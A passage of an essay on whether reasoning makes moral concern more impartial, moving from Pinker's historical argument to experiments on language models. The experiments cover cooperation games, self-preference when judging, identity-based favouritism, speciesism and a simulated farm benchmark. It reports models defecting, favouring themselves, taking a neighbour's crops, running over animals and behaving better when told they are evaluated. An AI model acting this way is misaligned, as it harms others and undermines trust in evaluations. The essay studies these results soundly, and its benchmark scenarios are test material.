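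Pinker gives reasoning part of the credit, borrowing Singer's image of reasoning as an escalator. He points to the Flynn effect, the rise in average intelligence-test scores of about three points per decade during the twentieth century. An average teenager of the early twenty-first century would have scored about 130 by the standards of 1910. The gains were largest on tests of abstract reasoning, such as completing patterns or saying what two things have in common. Pinker suggests that people who are used to abstract thinking can more easily step outside their own viewpoint and see their group as one among many. He calls the possible result a moral Flynn effect.

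He cites studies of individuals and countries to connect test scores with sympathy. In a large British study, children who scored higher at age ten expressed less racist and more socially liberal attitudes at thirty, and education accounted for part of the link. Countries with higher measured ability in the 1960s also tended to be more democratic decades later. But attitudes to race are a poor guide to impartiality in general, since people with higher ability dislike as many groups as other people do, only different ones. The comparison of countries cannot separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of everything else that goes with good schools.

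The twentieth-century rise in scores also coincides with only part of the decline in violence. Most of the fall in European homicide came earlier, as did Britain's abolition of slavery, so Pinker explains these changes partly by printing, literacy and the spread of ideas. Scores were rising in several countries during the decades that included both world wars. Violent crime increased across much of the West from the 1960s to the 1980s while scores kept rising. Some statisticians also argue that wars on the scale of the world wars are so rare that several decades without one don't establish a downward trend.

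Some of the improvement may reflect corrected beliefs rather than wider sympathy. Europeans once executed women for supposedly using witchcraft to destroy crops and kill children. People who stopped believing in witches had no reason to continue the executions, even if they cared about their neighbours no more than before. Better reasoning helped here by correcting a mistaken belief rather than by making people more impartial.

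### Factory farms and educated racists

Industrial animal farming is the largest counterexample to the claim that sympathy has widened. According to United Nations figures, people now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, about ten times as many as in the early 1960s, while the human population has nearly tripled. Schwitzgebel and colleagues cite an estimate that if Americans ate 3% less meat, farmers would raise 256 million fewer land animals a year, which implies a total of about 8.5 billion in the United States. By the same estimate, 98% of them are in factory farms.

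Pinker counts animals among the beneficiaries of moral progress, and he has some evidence. Laws against cruelty have multiplied, and many people now disapprove of blood sports that their great-grandparents enjoyed. People may care somewhat more about animals than they did in 1900 and still harm far more of them, because factory farms made meat cheap and keep the animals out of sight. Consumers who give a chicken's suffering a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.001 may still buy chicken every week. The growth of factory farming doesn't prove that concern shrank, but it shows that any increase did little to restrain people once cruelty became profitable and convenient.

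Pinker thinks reasoning leads people away from violence if they care about their own well-being and belong to a community of others who can affect it and reason with them. This may explain why animals gained so little, since chickens can't affect people's well-being or reason with them.

Educated people have also supported racial hierarchy. In the early twentieth century many leading scientists endorsed eugenics, the programme of improving humanity by controlling who had children, and often ranked races by supposed ability. In 1927 the United States Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation by eight votes to one. Eight of the fifteen men who met at Wannsee in 1942 to organise the murder of Europe's Jews held doctorates. Schwitzgebel and colleagues list joining the Nazi party in the 1930s among the kinds of conduct on which ethicists did no better than other professors.

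The men who made the claims of racial science would have scored well on almost any test of abstract reasoning, so high ability did not protect them from error. Pinker can reply that racial science was bad science and that better reasoning eventually exposed it, which is true of many of its factual claims. But it would be circular to call these men's reasoning poor just because it led to racism.

### Trade, institutions and revolt

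Pinker names other causes of the decline in violence. Governments with courts and police reduced the need for revenge. Trade made other people more valuable alive than dead. Women gained influence, and literacy, travel and the mass media made strangers' lives easier to imagine. Several of these could reduce violence without making anyone more impartial. For example, a merchant who spares a foreigner in order to trade with him may not care about the foreigner's welfare at all.

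Excluded people also forced others to take account of their interests. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose up in 1791, and France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, though Napoleon later restored it in some. A large revolt in Jamaica began in December 1831, and the British Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act in 1833. Women and colonised peoples campaigned for decades before they won the vote or independence. In each case, people in power had reasons to give way that did not depend on caring more about those they ruled.

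Argument and pressure often worked together, though. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, asked white Americans how they could celebrate their own liberty while denying it to others. This appeal to consistency had force because his audience already professed a belief in liberty, and his eloquence made it harder to claim that Black people were incapable of reasoning. Historians can show that such arguments persuaded particular readers. It is much harder to say how much sooner slavery ended because of them, because there is no comparable case with the same revolts and trade but without the arguments.

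## Experiments on language models

Researchers can put the same question to a language model hundreds of times, with and without reasoning, and compare the answers directly, which historians cannot do. A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They then train it further to give the kinds of answers people want, a stage called post-training. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and many recent models let the user switch this on or off.

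*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tests five models on the same 100 moral scenarios, changing only the reasoning setting. This design is cleaner than comparing two related models, one built for reasoning and one not, as many other studies do. Those models also differ in their training, so reasoning may not be the cause of a difference in their answers.

As far as anyone knows, a model gains nothing from the points it wins in a game. These experiments can show whether a model chooses as an egoist would, but not whether it has interests of its own to favour.

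### Cooperation with and without reasoning

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had models play a four-player public goods game, in which a player who contributes 100 points loses 50 and the other three gain 50 each. They first tested GPT-4o, a model without built-in reasoning, which contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. When they had it write out five or six reasoning steps first, cooperation fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps it contributed in 33% of trials. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again reduced cooperation by a similar amount.

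They then compared models from four developers, dating from between May 2024 and February 2025, in several games. In the dictator game, a player decides how many of 100 points to give to a partner who has none.

| Models, without and with reasoning | Contributed in the public goods game | Average gift in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 | 96% and 20% | 50 and 42 points |
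| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100% and 2% | 47 and 30 points |
| DeepSeek's V3 and R1 | 23% and 0% | 49 and 28 points |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 99% and 93% | 41 and 32 points |

Reasoning went with less giving in every row, but the size of the difference varied widely. The last row is the only one in which the researchers switched reasoning on and off in a single model, and there the difference was only six contributions in a hundred. OpenAI released o1 seven months after GPT-4o and trained it differently, so the drop from 96% to 20% may not be due to reasoning alone. The drop within GPT-4o is better evidence that reasoning itself can reduce cooperation, at least in that model.

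Li and Shirado also had groups of four models play ten rounds, telling them after each round what the others had done. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of only o1 earned 740. These figures appear to be each group's total gain, which would be 4,000 if all four players contributed in every round, since each contribution of 100 points becomes 200. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its points while GPT-4o contributed. But GPT-4o then began to contribute less, and groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. Individual copies of o1 therefore did worse together than copies of GPT-4o did together, so reasoning did not make these groups better at serving even their members' own interests.

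### Selfishness or a reading of the prompt

The instructions did not ask the models to maximise their points. They told each model that it was taking part in a study, explained the rules, and said that everything else, including "preferable strategies", was uncertain. But the game is a standard textbook example, in which a player who wants as many points as possible should keep them. A model that has learned to reason step by step may treat the game as that textbook problem. In one trial, GPT-4o's own list of reasoning steps ended with considering uncertainty and ensuring self-interest. The request to reflect may also have suggested to the model that its first answer was wrong.

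Simple greed does not easily explain the models' other choices. A player who wanted only points would give nothing in the dictator game, yet o1 gave 42 on average and gave nothing in only 16% of trials. DeepSeek's R1 never contributed to the common pot, but in all 100 trials of another game it gave up 6 points to take 30 from someone who had robbed a third person.

No single weight on others' points explains o1's choices either. In the dictator game, each point given away moves from the player to the partner, so a player who values others' points at any fixed weight below 1 keeps everything. In the public goods game, a player contributes at any weight above one third. A player who gives away 42 points in the first game should therefore nearly always contribute in the second.

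A preference for equal shares could explain both results. Someone with that preference would give about half in the dictator game. In the public goods game, he would keep his points if he expected the other three to keep theirs, because contributing would leave him with 50 and each of them with 150. Reasoning may therefore have led the models to predict less cooperation from the other players, rather than to give less weight to those players' interests. Li and Shirado neither told the models how the others would play nor recorded the models' predictions, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

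*Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) notes that slight changes to the prompt significantly affect models' decisions. One wording of a game is therefore a poor basis for estimating how much weight a model gives to anyone.

Helping is a better test when the helper gives up nothing, since giving any positive weight to others is then enough reason to help. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports such an experiment, in which some models still withheld help. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, used words such as "leverage" and "negotiate" 373 times in its written reasoning, although the task involved no market or money. It seems to have treated a shared task as a contest. GPT-4.1 mini, also from 2025, rarely wrote about withholding help but did badly because it was incompetent at the task. Someone who looked only at the results might have thought both models were selfish.

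### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Li and Shirado's experiments on models released in 2026. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the nearest substitute. Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including two models from 2025 that were tested with and without reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at almost the same rate both ways, 39.3% and 39.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without reasoning and 26.5% with it.

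A model's developer predicted how often it cooperated better than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano (August 2025) to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). Over successive generations, cooperation fell among OpenAI's small models and rose among Google's. The models differed much less in how well they played competitive games. The orthogonality thesis allows for this kind of separation between skill and goals.

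Cooperation also depends heavily on the set-up. Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed in all 100 of Li and Shirado's public goods games, but in Affonso's games it cooperated only 8.3% of the time overall and at most 18.5% in any round. Affonso used repeated games, told the models how many rounds they would play, and labelled the choices with random letters. The larger Claude models faced only opponents with fixed strategies, while Haiku also played against other models, so the difference in opponents may explain part of the gap between them.

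The last rounds of Affonso's games help separate concern for others from concern for reputation. Even an egoist has a reason to cooperate early in a repeated game, because the other player may cooperate in return, but has no such reason in the final round. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round ten, compared with 10% to 20% for people in such games. This is consistent with Claude valuing the other player's points, though Affonso notes that the Claude models may not have worked out that they could defect in the last round without retaliation.

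Reasoning can also remove mistakes that look like a lack of concern for others. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) covers Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, reasoning models from late 2025 and early 2026. They cooperated every time in a harmony game, in which a player's cooperation is best for both players. Models without reasoning sometimes refused, though they had nothing to gain by it.

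Models without reasoning are not reliably generous either. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model from 2025, always cooperated in a public goods game with no record of earlier rounds, but cooperated only about 70% of the time with a record of 80 rounds.

### How models rate their own answers

Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of others, because human judges are slow and expensive. A model that judges its own answers may show self-preference bias by rating them higher than their quality warrants. Early tests compared the ratings a model gave its own answers with those it gave other models' answers. A model whose answers are better should rate them higher, so a higher rating alone doesn't show bias.

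Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, corrected for answer quality by subtracting a reference rating from the model's own. The model compares pairs of answers to the same question, one its own and one a rival's, and picks the better one. Three other models judge the same pairs, and their combined verdicts are the reference rating. If a model prefers its own answer in 60% of pairs and the reference judges prefer it in 50%, its self-preference score is 10 percentage points. To check the reference, the researchers had people judge 100 pairs, and the people agreed with it on 74.

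The correction can reverse the conclusion. Qwen2.5-72B, a model the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024, preferred its own answers to those of a Llama model in 52.3% of pairs, while the reference judges preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5%. By this measure, the model slightly underrated its own answers, although the first figure alone would suggest a slight bias in their favor.

Chen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, each against the same rival. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), scored 41.7 points, while the model with 14 billion scored 2.1. At first sight, more capable models seem to favour themselves much less.

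But a weak judge can get a high self-preference score without favouring itself. Suppose a tiny model's answers deserve to win 8% of the time, but it can't tell good answers from bad ones and guesses. It will pick its own answer about half the time and score 42 points, the gap between 50% and 8%. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tests for this by replacing the judge's own answers with equally wrong answers from another model. If the judge chooses those just as often, the cause is uncertainty about quality rather than bias towards itself. In reruns of four earlier studies, such uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. Much of the improvement with model size may therefore come from better judgement of quality rather than greater impartiality.

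Chen and colleagues tested whether reasoning helped by comparing three models built on the same 32-billion-parameter base. Two of the three are reasoning models from early 2025.

| Model | Own answers preferred by the model itself | By the reference judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, no built-in reasoning | 62.8% | 60.2% | 2.6 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, reasoning | 53.8% | 49.0% | 4.8 points |
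| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 93.0% | 92.4% | 0.6 points |

The paper's text attributes the 2.6-point figure to the 72-billion-parameter model, but its table attributes it to the 32-billion one. The table is almost certainly right, since the larger model rated itself below the reference in the comparison above.

One reasoning model scored worse than the ordinary model and the other scored better, so these results show no reliable benefit from reasoning. Even the better score, from QwQ-32B, is hard to interpret, because the model deserved to win 92.4% of the time and so had little room to overrate itself. In Chen and colleagues' formula, the chance that a judge picks its own answer depends on the quality gap plus the bias, through an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0% and 100%. A bias that raised this chance from 50% to 62% would raise it from 92.4% to only about 95%. Allowing for this, QwQ-32B's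 bias was probably close to the ordinary model's.

More recent results do not support the idea that models generally favour themselves. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compares answers of equal quality and finds that 8 of 20 models favoured their own, 9 favoured the other model's, and 3 were close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) had the strongest bias against its own answers. However, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still finds some self-preference on a set of coding tasks when the outputs compared are equally predictable to the judge, so familiarity with a style of writing doesn't fully explain it.

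### A preference that follows the name

A model may also favour itself by name. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, ran 72 experiments on eight models from 2024 and 2025. In the basic task, they asked a model to put one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each word in a list of good and bad words. A model with no preference would match its own name with good words and its rival's with bad ones about half the time. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, when used through their public websites, did so between 87% and 98% of the time.

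Lehr and colleagues then repeated the test with GPT-4o through the API, and the preference vanished. On the website, hidden instructions identify the model as ChatGPT. The API gave no such instructions, and without them GPT-4o might even identify itself as Claude. The researchers could therefore assign it an identity, true or false.

| What the researchers told GPT-4o | Favoured GPT over Gemini | Favoured GPT over Claude |
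|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its identity | 53% | 51% |
| That it was ChatGPT | 94% | 91% |
| That it was the rival model | 0.2% | 0.4% |

When given a rival's name, GPT-4o almost always favoured the rival. Gemini 2.0 Flash also switched to favouring Claude when told that it was Claude, but became roughly neutral when told that it was GPT. Models even preferred an invented model called Kingo when given that name. Merely mentioning a name did not have this effect, since telling a model "You are not ChatGPT" often strengthened its preference for the rival.

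The preference extended to decisions. Lehr and colleagues asked models to rate a job candidate who praised one AI model and was dismissive of another. On a seven-point scale, GPT-4o gave the candidate 5.17 for praising GPT and 4.98 for praising Gemini when it was assigned the identity of ChatGPT. When it was assigned the identity of Gemini, the ratings were 5.05 and 5.12. Models favoured the option linked with their assigned identity in 20 of 24 such tests, which also covered security software and a medical chatbot. The differences were small but could decide between two similar candidates.

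This self-preference is strange because it followed whichever name the models were given and did not stay with the system that was actually answering. A selfish person would not start putting a neighbour's interests first after being given the neighbour's name. The models seem to have learned that whatever "I" refers to is good, probably from text by people who tend to think well of themselves, and then to have applied this to the name they were given.

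Lehr and colleagues doubt that the models were only playing a role, because instructions to be neutral and unbiased barely reduced the preference. That doesn't rule out role-play, since a model can play a character who thinks he is unbiased. The experiments varied identity rather than the amount of reasoning, so they cannot show whether more reasoning would weaken the preference.

### Nations and other groups

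Assigned identities also changed which company the models preferred. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google 98% of the time when Lehr and colleagues told it that it was ChatGPT, and 10% of the time when they told it that it was Gemini. This preference for the company behind the assigned identity resembles ethnocentric bias.

Few studies of group favouritism compare models of different sizes. *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* (2023) includes such a comparison, using three small models from the Pythia family. The researchers collected sentences that the models wrote about "we" and "they", then compared how often each kind was positive or negative.

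| Pythia model | Odds of a positive sentence, "we" compared with "they" | Odds of a negative sentence, "they" compared with "we" |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 2.03 times | 2.85 times |
| 160 million parameters | 2.35 times | 2.42 times |
| 410 million parameters | 1.88 times | 1.79 times |

If a third of a model's sentences about "they" were positive, twice the odds would mean that half of its sentences about "we" were positive. Hostility towards outsiders fell as the models grew, while warmth towards insiders showed no steady trend. All three models are smaller than the smallest that Chen and colleagues tested, so the comparison provides little evidence about modern models.

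*Obscured but Not Erased* (2025) compares larger models from 2024 on questions about people of different nationalities. When a question lacked the information needed to answer it, GPT-4o mini relied on stereotypes more (bias score 0.102) than GPT-4o did (0.035). But a model that doesn't rely on stereotypes at all could still favour one nation.

Research on national favouritism in newer models suggests that it depends more on developers' choices than on the models' ability. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) concludes that geopolitical bias in 14 models comes from post-training. The language of the prompt also changes the bias. After post-training, the only model to favour France was the one from the French company Mistral, and only when researchers prompted it in French.

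Models don't always side with their makers' countries, however. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that each of three models matched the answers of people from another country better than those of people from its country of origin. Nor do models reliably side with the user's country. *Poli-Bias* (2026) finds that mentioning the user's nationality moved 12% to 33% of answers about international conflicts towards the user's country and 7% to 23% away from it. The net shift was statistically significant for only one model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. None of these results shows how a model's national favouritism changes when it reasons more.

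### Judgements about animals

Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, tested 17 models released between 2022 and 2025 on a set of 1,003 statements called SpeciesismBench. In a typical statement, the speaker praises a pigskin jacket for being soft or finds goose liver too delicious to worry about how people make it. The researchers asked each model whether each statement was speciesist and, separately, whether it was morally wrong. On average, models labelled 86% of the statements speciesist but only 34% wrong.

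The researchers conclude that the models recognise speciesism but fail to condemn it, which is close to the distinction between misjudging others and giving them little weight. But every statement in the set was speciesist by the researchers' standards, so a model that tended to answer yes would score well on recognition even if it couldn't identify speciesism. Failing to condemn praise for a leather jacket can also be reasonable, since one can object to leather without thinking the praise is wrong in itself.

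More capable models did not consistently recognise or condemn speciesism more often. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4 condemned 30%, 19% and 21% of the statements, respectively. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, from January 2025, recognised only 47% as speciesist and condemned about 23%. The recognition rate of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 was 11 percentage points lower than V3's, but its condemnation rate was 8 points higher.

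The models' answers varied with how people use an animal. They condemned 49% of statements about fur but only 28% of those about meat. Both uses involve killing the animal, so the difference seems to reflect opinions common in Western countries more than a general principle.

Jotautaitė and colleagues also gave seven models questionnaires designed for people. Most models scored lower than the average American on a direct measure of speciesism. But in the sinking-boat dilemmas, nearly all chose to save one human rather than a hundred dogs or pigs, a stronger preference for humans than adults showed.

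A third test helps explain the conflict. A human and a chimpanzee are dying of the same disease, and there is medicine for only one. Both are described as equally able to suffer, but their stated mental capacities vary between versions. When their capacities were equal, all seven models answered that saving either was equally right, whereas people preferred to save the human. When the chimpanzee had the higher capacities, five models favoured the chimpanzee and two were neutral.

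The models' choices may therefore depend on mental capacity rather than species. The boat dilemmas don't describe anyone's mental capacity, so the models would have to treat the human's as greater by default. If so, they lack one form of anthropocentric bias but still don't treat all lives equally, because they also preferred the more capable of two humans more strongly than people did.

The researchers treat this interpretation as provisional. Mental capacity was the most prominent fact in each description, and the models might have given weight to any fact that stood out, even an irrelevant one. Their training text may also have included the questionnaires, and they may have learned which answers sound enlightened.

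### What models do when an animal is in the way

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) examines models' choices rather than their opinions. In a simulated farm, a model drives two tractors to bring in corn. When an animal blocks the route, the model can drive over it without using extra fuel or go around it, which usually takes 2 units of fuel out of about 200. Hitting a rock also uses fuel, and the models avoided rocks almost every time, so they understood the controls when they killed animals.

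The researchers used two sets of instructions. One said that the team's score would depend on crops delivered, teamwork and "your morality", without defining it. The other didn't mention morality. The researchers also tested two models from 2025 with reasoning on and off. The table shows how often each model drove over the animal.

| Model | Morality mentioned, reasoning on | Morality mentioned, reasoning off | Not mentioned, reasoning on | Not mentioned, reasoning off |
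|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 94.3% | 98.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 60.9% | 91.0% | 98.3% |

When models reasoned, they spared most of the animals if the instructions mentioned morality and hardly any if they didn't. Haiku 4.5 used its reasoning to apply whichever criteria it had been given. When the instructions included the word "morality", it reasoned that a moral agent would use the fuel to spare a pig. Without that word, it reasoned that the pig was an obstacle that would not damage the tractor. The pattern resembles Stanovich and West's finding that intelligent people set their own opinions aside mainly when told to.

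The 2026 models responded to the instructions in the same way. With reasoning on, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra ran over 0.4% of the animals when the instructions mentioned morality and 100% when they did not. More reasoning helped only some models. Raising reasoning from low to high cut the rate for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 from 20.3% to 10.2%, while Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at 0.6% throughout.

Brazilek and colleagues also varied how much extra fuel it took to drive around the animals. This comes close to measuring how much weight a model gives an animal's life compared with fuel. Sonnet 5 killed 17% of the animals when a detour took 1 extra unit of fuel and 38.7% when it took 8. But several models sometimes drove over animals even when the detour took no extra fuel, though a model that gave an animal's life even a very small positive weight should have gone around.

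The moral instruction had a narrow effect. Every model took corn from the neighbour's field, and mentioning morality did not significantly change how much they took. The researchers suggest this is because the game paused for a decision about each animal but never about the theft. Adding four short lines about driving the tractor also weakened the instruction's effect, raising Sonnet 5's killing rate from about 3% to 18% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from about 4% to 39%.

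The animals were simulated, and some models noted in their reasoning that they were in a game, so a model that drives over a simulated pig might spare a real one. Models might also treat real animals worse than simulated ones, since they may behave better when they suspect a test. Telling Sonnet 5 that it was being evaluated cut its rate from 19% to 10%, and telling it that the treatment of animals counted towards the score cut the rate to 0.6%.

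### Training, stated views and conduct

The effect of reasoning on a model may depend on how its developers trained it. Jotautaitė and colleagues suspect that models accept meat-eating because so much of their training text does, and because developers train them to suit human preferences. Affonso similarly attributes the differences in cooperation mainly to how each company trains its models. If reasoning draws out values that a model already has, it could make one company's model kinder and another's more selfish. An average over models would then depend on which companies were in the sample and would be little evidence about reasoning in general.

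Models' written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of why they made their choices. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* acknowledges that this reasoning may justify a choice without having caused it, much as people find reasons for what they already wanted to do.

A model's statements about animals can differ from how it treats them. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) points out that most tests of models' attitudes to animals examine only written answers, and instead has models book trips for customers. Two tests of conduct can also rank models differently. Brazilek and colleagues compared four models' results on the travel test and on their own farm test, and Gemini 2.5 Flash came first on the travel test and last on the farm test. The travel test measures whether a model notices a harm that nobody has mentioned, while the farm test measures whether it will pay to avoid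 a harm presented to it directly.

The models' written answers and actions also differed over which animals to protect. Jotautaitė and colleagues asked four models to continue sentences about killing or eating animals. The models usually complied when the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, but refused 95% of the time when it was a cat, dog or dolphin. In Brazilek and colleagues' farm experiment, all nine models in the main comparison spared farm animals more often than wild ones, and killed boars more often than pigs. The researchers suggest that the models were partly protecting the farmer's property.
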